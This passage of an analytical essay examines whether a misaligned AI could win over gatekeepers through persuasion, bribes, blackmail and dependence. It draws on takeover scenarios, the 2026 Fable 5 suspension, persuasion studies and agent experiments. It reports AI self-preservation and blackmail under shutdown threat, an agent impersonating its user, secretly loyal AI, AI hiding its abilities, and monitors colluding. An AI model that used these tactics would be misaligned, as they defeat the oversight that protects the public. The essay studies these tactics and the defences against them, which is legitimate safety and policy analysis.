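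The AI would tell different people different things. Some followers would treat it almost as a god, and others would see it as a useful economic partner. The most cynical would understand that they could not win and might as well join, like the gatekeepers who gave in because they expected everyone else to. Success would attract more followers, because the movement could offer them friendship, meaning and material benefits.

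The essay also explains why the AI would not simply win over the few executives who could switch it off. The attempt might split the company unless all the important people were won over at almost the same time. Even then, legislators, the public or a foreign government might become alarmed and shut the system down. The AI would therefore need supporters well beyond its own company.

The plan depends on a long period in which AI is persuasive but cannot yet safely seize power by other means, and on one system being far ahead of the rest, which the essay rates at only two out of ten at present. With several strong AI companies, one of their systems might try a faster route before a movement had time to grow. The essay also assumes that the AI can always find a next step that wins a little more support without causing alarm.

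One objection is that people who understand manipulation would notice it and stop it. The essay replies that those best placed to switch the system off might leave it running because they were making money from it or liked what it was promoting, which would be abdication.

### A company head with secretly loyal AI

In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, describes a human who uses AI to take power. The head of a fictional company called OpenBrain has its AI systems trained to be secretly loyal to him. He needs very little human help beyond a few submissive employees on the security and alignment teams, who give him the access he lacks after he tells them he is investigating spies.

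The government later sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain. Some members consider grabbing more power, but the AI dissuades them by exaggerating the risks. The committee and the AI then persuade the government to give OpenBrain its American rivals' computing power, supposedly to stay ahead of China. Ambitious people everywhere rely on the AI for advice, but the chief executive and his allies get better advice than his rivals. Other countries receive a share of the new technology and medicine, which makes them more willing to accept his plans for space.

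Most of these people are deceived rather than co-opted. The employees think they are helping to catch spies, and the committee thinks it controls the AI, so neither group knows there is a takeover to resist. Only the better advice and the gifts to other countries closely resemble Montesinos's payments or Orbán's advertising.

The scenario assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, that one company is far ahead, and that its head is willing to seize power. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a tension between the first two assumptions, since it is hard to be sure of instilling goals that nobody can check. Its members' guesses range from 2% to 20% for the chance that a chief executive becomes dictator with AI's help, provided AI itself does not take over.

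The AI in this story does what the chief executive wants, so it isn't misaligned. But the group points out that the story would look almost the same from outside if the AI were using him and planned to turn on him later. He would then be in the position of Papen, who helped Hitler become chancellor in 1933 and expected to control him.

### Whether a takeover would need supporters

Human helpers play some part in all these scenarios. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, argues that leaders could stop needing them. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. A leader with enough capable and loyal AI systems could replace them all. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve little, and the leader could discard the people who had supported the coup.

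In Forethought's scenario, nobody would have to be won over. The scenario assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and that armies and governments use it. Forethought acknowledges that both assumptions go well beyond the AI of 2025. Its report is mostly about human leaders, but it adds that a leader might unknowingly stage a coup with misaligned AI, which could then take power from him.

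On this argument, a leader can do without supporters only after the machines are in place, and people have to put them there. In one of the report's illustrations, military officials buy robot soldiers and have them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. In another, a popular president plans to run the executive branch with AI that puts his directives first. Some officials resign, but judges under pressure let the plan go ahead. The military officials and judges are gatekeepers who make their choices while the leader still depends on them.

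### AI agents as employers

AI agents already hire people, though for ordinary jobs. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, runs several small businesses in which AI agents make the decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that when Andon Labs' café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. At the company's San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers.

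In August 2026 the agent, Luna, fired a worker for the first time, Perrigo (2026) reports in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the shop's attendance policy but forgotten it, and someone had to tell it to look the policy up, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

The workers' legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Luna could hardly employ them itself, because an AI agent has no legal identity. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that a contract with an agent has to belong to someone else, such as its developer or the company that owns the account. Luna could hire and fire people only because a company had given it the job and took responsibility for its promises.

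Agents can find more casual help on RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 to let AI agents pay people for tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 job posts publicly visible on 20 February. Software had submitted 99 of them, about a third, through channels meant for programs. The median pay was $25 per worker. Some of the jobs were to open accounts for someone else, pose as another person, or follow social media pages for $1 each.

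This is weak evidence that AI systems were recruiting on their own initiative. People can use the same channels to post jobs in bulk, and Mehta and Deshkumar found clear signs that some did. They found only suggestive evidence of agents acting alone, such as an account named after a coding assistant hiring people for parts of a larger task. Workers could not tell agents from people either, because 300 of the 303 posts described the poster as human.

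Semafor later reported more than 11,000 job ads on the site. It describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. The agent seems to have decided on the purchase itself, but it was doing the job its owners wanted done.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal article, argues that an agent could commit physical crimes through people it hires this way, but it does not report an actual case. Such help would not require co-optation, because people who see only their own small task don't need to support its purpose or even know about it. Someone can photograph a building for $25 without knowing why, whereas a judge who rules for the government knows what the ruling does and is likely to want far more in return.

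### Agents under threat

*An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes an experiment that came closer to the kinds of people in the earlier cases. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent called Cass email, social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks. They asked it to report a pothole in London. Cass sent a complaint, then wrote to Fry's member of parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name.

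Cass later set up an online shop selling mugs. The team told it that they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it sold one by nine the next morning. Cass wrote to a newspaper's technology editor about the deadline and tried to interest the Science Museum in the mugs, but sold nothing. It had now approached a legislator and a journalist, though it offered neither a reward and asked the journalist only for help with a sale. This was an informal trial of one agent, with no unthreatened agent for comparison, so nobody can say how much the deadline affected its behaviour.

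Cass was also easy to manipulate. Fry posed as an engineer and told Cass that its memory was about to be wiped and could be restored only if it disclosed everything. Cass handed over its passwords and then posted them on a public website. Gatekeepers who deal with an agent may be able to win it over too.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a more controlled test of threats in 2025. It gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company. In the best-known version, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. In 100 runs with each model, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive 96 times, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80 times.

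The executive was a gatekeeper because he could decide whether the model kept running, and blackmail was also one of Montesinos's tools. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down. The results show that these models could find and use a threat under pressure, though they are little evidence of how often the models would do so in ordinary work. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The scenario gave the models a secret to exploit and no money, so it did not test whether they would have offered the executive a reward instead.

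### AI systems as negotiators

Anyone who wants to buy influence also has to bargain. In 2025 Anthropic let a modified version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Employees talked it into selling them goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and the shop lost money over time. Anthropic then tried again with a newer model and other changes, so the first result is a poor guide to current systems.

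An older system did better at winning human allies, though only in a game. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and can break them. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. Its partners risked only losing a game, and the rules fixed what each side could offer.

### Persuading the public and persuading officials

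The evidence on persuasion is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further AI moved it.

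| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

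In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that people who discussed a real petition with an AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had chatted about something neutral. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

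The effects fade over several months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A brief effect may be enough to win a single vote in parliament, but an AI would have to persuade a news editor or a judge repeatedly.

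All these participants were members of the public who had agreed to take part in a study. A senator or a chief justice has advisers, a career at stake and often a settled opinion, and may never agree to a long text conversation with a stranger's AI. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. This is a slight reason to expect less from AI with experts, though the well-informed participants were still members of the public rather than officials.

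*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests how easily arguments sway AI models acting as judges. It points to the same gap, noting that comparisons with people have mostly used paid survey respondents, and recommends studying senior lawyers and judges. In early work on lobbying, *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) had a model decide whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies and explain why, but did not test whether the model's work changed any legislator's mind.

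No AI system in these experiments and incidents bought influence over a gatekeeper on its own initiative. The payments went to shop staff and people running errands, and the blackmail took place in a fictional company. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because both sides of a successful bribe have reason to hide it, as Montesinos and the people he paid did until a tape leaked.

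## Whether an AI's rewards could win over gatekeepers

A misaligned AI looking for allies would face different gatekeepers from those Montesinos and Orbán faced. The head of the company that developed it can switch it off, and the board can replace a head who refuses. Officials can order the company to withdraw it, judges can uphold or suspend the order, and legislators can change the law behind it. The owners of the data centres where it runs can cut off its computing power. Journalists can alert the people who have these powers.

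### The order of June 2026

Some of these people used their power in June 2026. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials about Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had found prompts that made the model give out restricted information about cyberattacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the weakness was narrow, but he did not persuade them.

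Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. the next day. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company concluded it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. It objected, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

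Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

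A few officials had therefore taken one of the world's most capable models off the market in about a day, against its developer's wishes. But they were worried about people misusing the models, Anthropic obeyed the order, and nobody has reported that either model tried to stay available. The order is good evidence that the government can control a company, but weaker evidence that it could control an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere or gained influential allies.

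The order also shows why bribery could be difficult for an AI. A company head, a commerce secretary or a large cloud provider can each interrupt a model alone, so an AI that wants to keep running needs all of them not to act. Montesinos similarly needed every television channel to cooperate, but he did not need every legislator. Suppose ten people can each stop the AI, and each has a 90% chance of accepting its offer. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten accept is only 35%. The AI's task is easier if a new law is needed to restrain it, because it needs to win over only enough legislators to prevent a majority.

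### What an AI could offer

Montesinos paid opposition legislators, judges and television channels about $3.6 million a month in bribes, or $43 million a year. The AI agents that have hired people so far had far less to spend. Forethought expects that systems far more advanced than those of 2025 could generate trillions of dollars in revenue and investment, and even $1 trillion a year would be about 23,000 times what Montesinos spent on these bribes.

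That money would belong to the company that ran the AI. To pay bribes, the AI would have to divert it, earn other money in secret, or persuade someone to spend it. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A company of that size could afford Montesinos's whole budget, but its accountants would probably ask about unexplained payments to judges, though they would be less likely to notice them if the AI also kept the accounts.

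Cash would also do little to win over some of the most important gatekeepers. The heads of AI and cloud companies are often extremely rich, and Peru's television owners already had to be paid far more than its judges. An AI might do better with advice. It could help a senator plan a campaign, draft better speeches than her rivals have, and warn her about scandals, without a payment that anyone could trace. It can't appoint her to a ministry, as Hitler could appoint Papen's allies, but it may help her win votes. This help would be worth much less if her rivals could use an equally good system.

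### Why anyone would trust the promise

An AI's developers can shut it down, retrain it or replace it with a model with different aims. An AI has no legal identity, and no court would enforce a bribe in any case. A promise made by one copy of a model in one conversation also might not bind the other copies.

In a model of how leaders recruit supporters, Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, shows why doubts about a leader's survival raise the price of support. A ruler's captains must fight off challengers from time to time. Each captain bears a cost *c* in every fight and receives a steady income while the ruler survives. He will fight only if that income is at least

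*c* × (*δ* + *λ*) / *p*,

where *λ* is the number of challengers expected each year, *δ* is how heavily he discounts future pay, and *p* is the ruler's chance of winning a fight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is 10, *λ* is 0.4 and *δ* is 0.1. A ruler who wins 80% of fights must pay each captain 6.25 a year, while one who wins 20% must pay 25. An AI that its developers may replace within months is in the weaker ruler's position.

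Myerson also considers what happens after the ruler wins. If the captains deal with the ruler separately and don't hear from each other, he can stop paying some of them without alarming the rest. The captains foresee this, so he can recruit only a limited number. He can recruit more if they meet at court and would all desert him for cheating any one of them, because accepting this check on his power makes his promises believable.

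A misaligned AI would struggle to offer its supporters such a check, because they probably could not depose it once it had taken over. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) similarly argues, drawing on research about war, that a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. Hitler's guarantees to the Centre Party deputies had the same problem.

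A human intermediary, such as a lawyer or foundation, might hold the money and pay the gatekeeper even if someone had switched the AI off by then. But the intermediary could keep the money or report the scheme, and would be one more person for the AI to win over. Intermediaries who didn't know whom they were working for would be safer for the AI but could promise less on its behalf.

A gatekeeper who is paid immediately doesn't need to trust the AI, but the AI has to rely on the gatekeeper to keep their side of the deal. An AI could instead pay monthly, as Montesinos did, for as long as it kept running. Monthly payments could win years of small favours from a regulator. They would be less suited to buying one irreversible decision, because the AI might not need the regulator afterwards.

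### Threats without police

Elected leaders who dismantle checks can add threats to their rewards, since they control licences, tax offices and police. *Plata o Plomo?* ("silver or lead?"; Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models groups that use both bribes and threats of punishment to influence policy. In the model, the threats also make public office less attractive to able people, so the damage goes beyond the decisions directly affected.

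An AI has no police to threaten people with, but it may know their secrets, because people let AI assistants read their email and documents. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) considers an AI that works inside the company developing it. Such an AI could blackmail an employee into arguing for it in meetings, giving it more access to the company's systems, or helping it copy itself to computers outside the company. This is a more realistic worry than an AI threatening a chief justice, because the employee works in the same company as the AI and controls something it needs.

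Blackmail would be much riskier for an AI than it was for Montesinos. A Peruvian judge who reported him had to rely on other officials whom he might also control, whereas an engineer could report an AI's threat to people able to switch it off that day. The threat would work best on someone who fears exposure more than they fear the AI, and who thinks the secret will come out even after a shutdown.

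An AI could also gain use of the police and tax offices by helping a leader who already controls them. The danger would then come from their alliance, but gatekeepers might see only an unusually effective president.

Protecting officials against bribes can make threats more likely. *Plata y Plomo*, a study of Italian towns, found that higher pay for members of municipal cabinets led to more criminal attacks on them. The study's explanation is that better-paid politicians are less willing to serve criminal interests. An AI without criminal allies could not respond with such attacks, but it could look harder for secrets to use against officials.

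### Many offers and one informant

A single stolen tape brought Montesinos down. If each person who takes a bribe has a 2% chance of talking, the chance that nobody talks is 67% with 20 recipients and 13% with 100. People who refuse a bribe are a greater risk, since they have nothing to hide.

An AI has some advantages in winning over gatekeepers. It can hold thousands of private conversations at once and ask for harmless favours before it risks an improper offer. It can pose as a human consultant, so a recipient who confesses may be able to expose only a false name. But AI companies keep records. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A misaligned model would have to keep evidence out of those records or prevent anyone from checking them.

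Secrecy also makes it harder for the AI to win trust. In Myerson's model, supporters trust a ruler more when they can tell one another how he has treated them. But if an AI lets the people it rewards talk to one another, each of them learns the names of others they could betray. If it keeps them apart to prevent this, none of them can tell whether it has kept its promises to the others.

### Whether others are expected to accept

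An AI that bribes gatekeepers in secret has no public victories to show them, as Chávez had with his election results and Trump with his law-firm deals. It can tell each gatekeeper that the others have already agreed, but gatekeepers who know each other can check whether this is true.

Gatekeepers may, however, believe that restraint is pointless even if the AI has offered them nothing. The head of an AI company may expect a rival to release a dangerous system if she does not, and officials may expect China to build one. Expectations can also favour restraint. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in the same month that the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, and could see what might happen if it refused to.

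### Dependence without an offer

So far the AI has had to offer a particular person something in return for a decision. But gatekeepers may hesitate to restrain a system simply because they profit from it or rely on it. This is a form of co-optation too, since the system gives possible opponents something of value, though nobody need have planned it. It avoids most of the difficulties of bribery:

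| Condition | Secret bribes | Ordinary dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Means | The AI must divert or earn money | Users already gain time and profit |
| Trust | Nobody can enforce the promise | The benefits arrive every day |
| Threat | Blackmail may lead to a shutdown | A shutdown itself hurts users |
| Secrecy | One informant can expose the scheme | There is no scheme to expose |
| Belief about others | Each recipient must guess | Everyone can see that others use the system |

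Dependence on an AI system raises the cost of acting against it, which Grillo and colleagues call *c*. Suppose an official expects harm worth 50 from leaving a system in use, and *c* is 10 in the system's first month but 100 once hospitals and banks rely on it. The official will withdraw the system in the first month but not later, even though the danger is the same.

The June order provoked some of the resistance this would predict. Two days later, more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They argued that it had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A British member of parliament pointed out that hospitals had been using Fable 5. The US government restored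 access to Mythos 5 for more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies about a week before it lifted the order.

These people may well have been right. A tool that finds security flaws is useful to defenders, and a gatekeeper should count that benefit. Such benefits also make dependence harder to deal with than bribery, because a person who argues for keeping a useful system can be sincere, well informed and still biased by what it earns them.

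The same events give reasons to doubt that dependence is already very strong. The government acted despite the cost, and the warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon may not have volunteered the warning, since one unnamed source said the government had asked for its opinion. Customers could also still use Anthropic's older models, so this was a fairly mild test of dependence.

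Dependence on AI in general also gives little protection to any one model. A hospital that needs an AI system can switch to a competing supplier. A misaligned model would be much better protected if it had no close substitute, or if the competing models had the same fault.

### Outbidding the AI

In the theory of vote buying, a second bidder usually makes a bribe more expensive. People could make a rival bid by offering the AI a better deal than it could expect from trying to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* develops this idea for AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims but are still too weak to take over. Under such a deal, a system might reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, report security holes, or disclose the signals it uses to collude with other AIs.

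An early system may have good reason to accept an offer, because it expects its developers to replace it soon and its successors may not share its goals. Suppose a takeover is worth 100 to it and has a 1% chance of success, so trying is worth 1. If people offer it 4 and it thinks there is a 50% chance they will honour the offer, the offer is worth 2 and it should accept. If its chance of success were 20%, trying would be worth 20, and people would have to offer more than 40 with the same 50% chance. The example shows why Redwood Research concentrates on early systems, though the numbers are invented and leave out the possibility that an AI would be content with much less than everything.

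The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests but refuse to fund anything harmful. The foundation would probably hold most of the money until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Redwood Research also suggests paying at once when an AI can immediately show better behaviour, since a record of kept promises would make later offers more believable.

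People may also struggle to convince an AI that their offers are real, because safety researchers routinely put AI systems in invented situations to see what they do. An offer of money for a confession could easily be another test. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment. An AI that confesses also gives its developers a reason to retrain it.

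Nobody knows what an AI would accept as payment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of lying to the experimenters. Some offers included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Transformer reports that Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and that the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering a chance to take its objection directly to Fish. The model responded to having a way to object, but the experiment gives little reason to think it cared about payment.

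Badly designed rewards could encourage misconduct. If a company pays $5,000 for each proven instance of past scheming, an AI could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. A single payment for revealing a previously unknown fault would give the AI less reason to create new ones.

Even so, people have one clear advantage over a misaligned AI in making deals, because they can negotiate openly, write contracts and set up institutions that survive a change of staff. But a company has to decide to use this advantage before it knows whether its AI is scheming, and it may have little commercial reason to hurry.

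### An AI that no longer needs anyone

All this matters only while the AI needs gatekeepers' consent. Like the coup leaders in Forethought's report, a misaligned AI might eventually discard the people who helped it.

Mohseni sets out when people could still bargain with an AI that did not care about them. Let *θ* be the share of its full output that the AI can produce without people, and *γ* the cost people can impose on it if bargaining fails, as a share of that output. Let *x* be the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI. The AI will accept an arrangement that leaves them better off than that only if

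*x* < 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

Suppose *x* is 0.2 and *γ* is 0.05. If the AI can produce 60% of its output alone, the right-hand side is 0.45 and such an arrangement is possible. If it can produce 90% alone, the right-hand side falls to 0.15 and people have too little leverage. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that *θ* rises and *γ* falls as AI improves. New kinds of work that only people can do might keep the AI dependent on them for much longer.

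A gatekeeper considering a bribe from an AI has a strong reason to refuse, because granting the favour might end the AI's need for people.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives the stronger party more reason for restraint. It argues that even a misaligned, greedy AI much stronger than humanity might avoid taking everything if people could move to a rival AI, or if it was patient enough to prefer a steady share of what they produce. Even an AI with no lasting stake in humanity could find it worthwhile to pay people in advance, because it can't steal goods that nobody has made yet, and people could threaten to produce only enough to live on.

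Thompson and Mohseni disagree mainly about whether a very capable AI would still want what people produce. If it did, people could effectively threaten to withhold future work. If machines could make the same things more cheaply, the AI would have no reason to pay people for them and might want the land and energy people use. Thompson's argument is therefore most convincing for a period when AI is powerful but robots and chip factories still need human workers.

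Rewards to gatekeepers would also matter most in such a period, because a weak AI has too little to offer and a fully independent one doesn't need to offer anything. Nobody knows how long the period would last. It could be short if AI speeds up its own development, but even then, a few votes or a missed shutdown order might be all the AI needed from people.

### Defences that carry over

Some of the measures that worked against elected leaders, or might have, could also work against an AI. A government could, as McMillan and Zoido suggested for networks like Montesinos's, promise immunity and cash to anyone who reported a bribe from an AI, including people who had already accepted one. The promise would be most useful if made early, because people who have done several favours have more to confess. The government would also need investigators who could tell a real offer from one faked by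 a competitor.

A chief executive may be afraid to pause a model alone because she could lose customers to rivals, much as Paul Weiss feared losing clients to other law firms. If several companies agreed beforehand to pause together on clear evidence of bribery or blackmail, each would risk less by reporting it. After the June dispute, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of attempts to bypass safeguards and a shared plan for responding (Bove). This work addresses a narrower problem, but it suggests that competitors can agree on such rules when they expect the government to act if they don't.

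The agreement should not depend only on how capable a model seems. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any highly capable AI, even a well-aligned one has a reason to hide its abilities. Joint control also matters for computing power. An AI that can rent from any of several similar suppliers can play them against one another, as Montesinos did with legislators. Suppliers who act together can threaten to withhold computing power, but they might use that threat for their own benefit, so their control does not automatically protect everyone else.

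Peru's Channel N showed how useful one outlet outside the network can be. For AI, the equivalent might be a newspaper, auditor or regulator that could survive without the company's money and do its work without the company's model. The need to work without the model is easy to overlook, but an investigator who asks an AI to summarise ten thousand documents about its own conduct gives it a chance to leave something out.

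Mohseni models this danger for AI systems that monitor one another. Suppose well-aligned systems leave people 20% of resources and misaligned ones leave them nothing. Honest monitors catch a misaligned system 80% of the time and take half its resources, an expected penalty of 40%. If the monitors come from the same population as the systems they watch, misaligned systems die out if they make up less than half of it, because 1 − 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Above half, too few monitors are honest and the misaligned systems take over. Monitors from outside the population avoid this tipping point.

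All these defences give someone the power to stop an AI, and an elected leader who wants to dismantle democratic checks could misuse that power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order arbitrary because it followed no agreed test and used export law for a purpose the law was not designed to serve. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, though the White House adviser David Sacks denied any connection. Bove points out that Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which gave it another reason to avoid a long quarrel.

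In August, the administration reportedly settled a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most advanced models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Unpublished rules make it easier for officials to trade approval for political support, as Chávez could with broadcasting licences. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the process set out in law, with clear and fair rules. Courts could then check whether an official had used the power for its proper purpose, as long as their review did not delay an order that had to take effect within hours.
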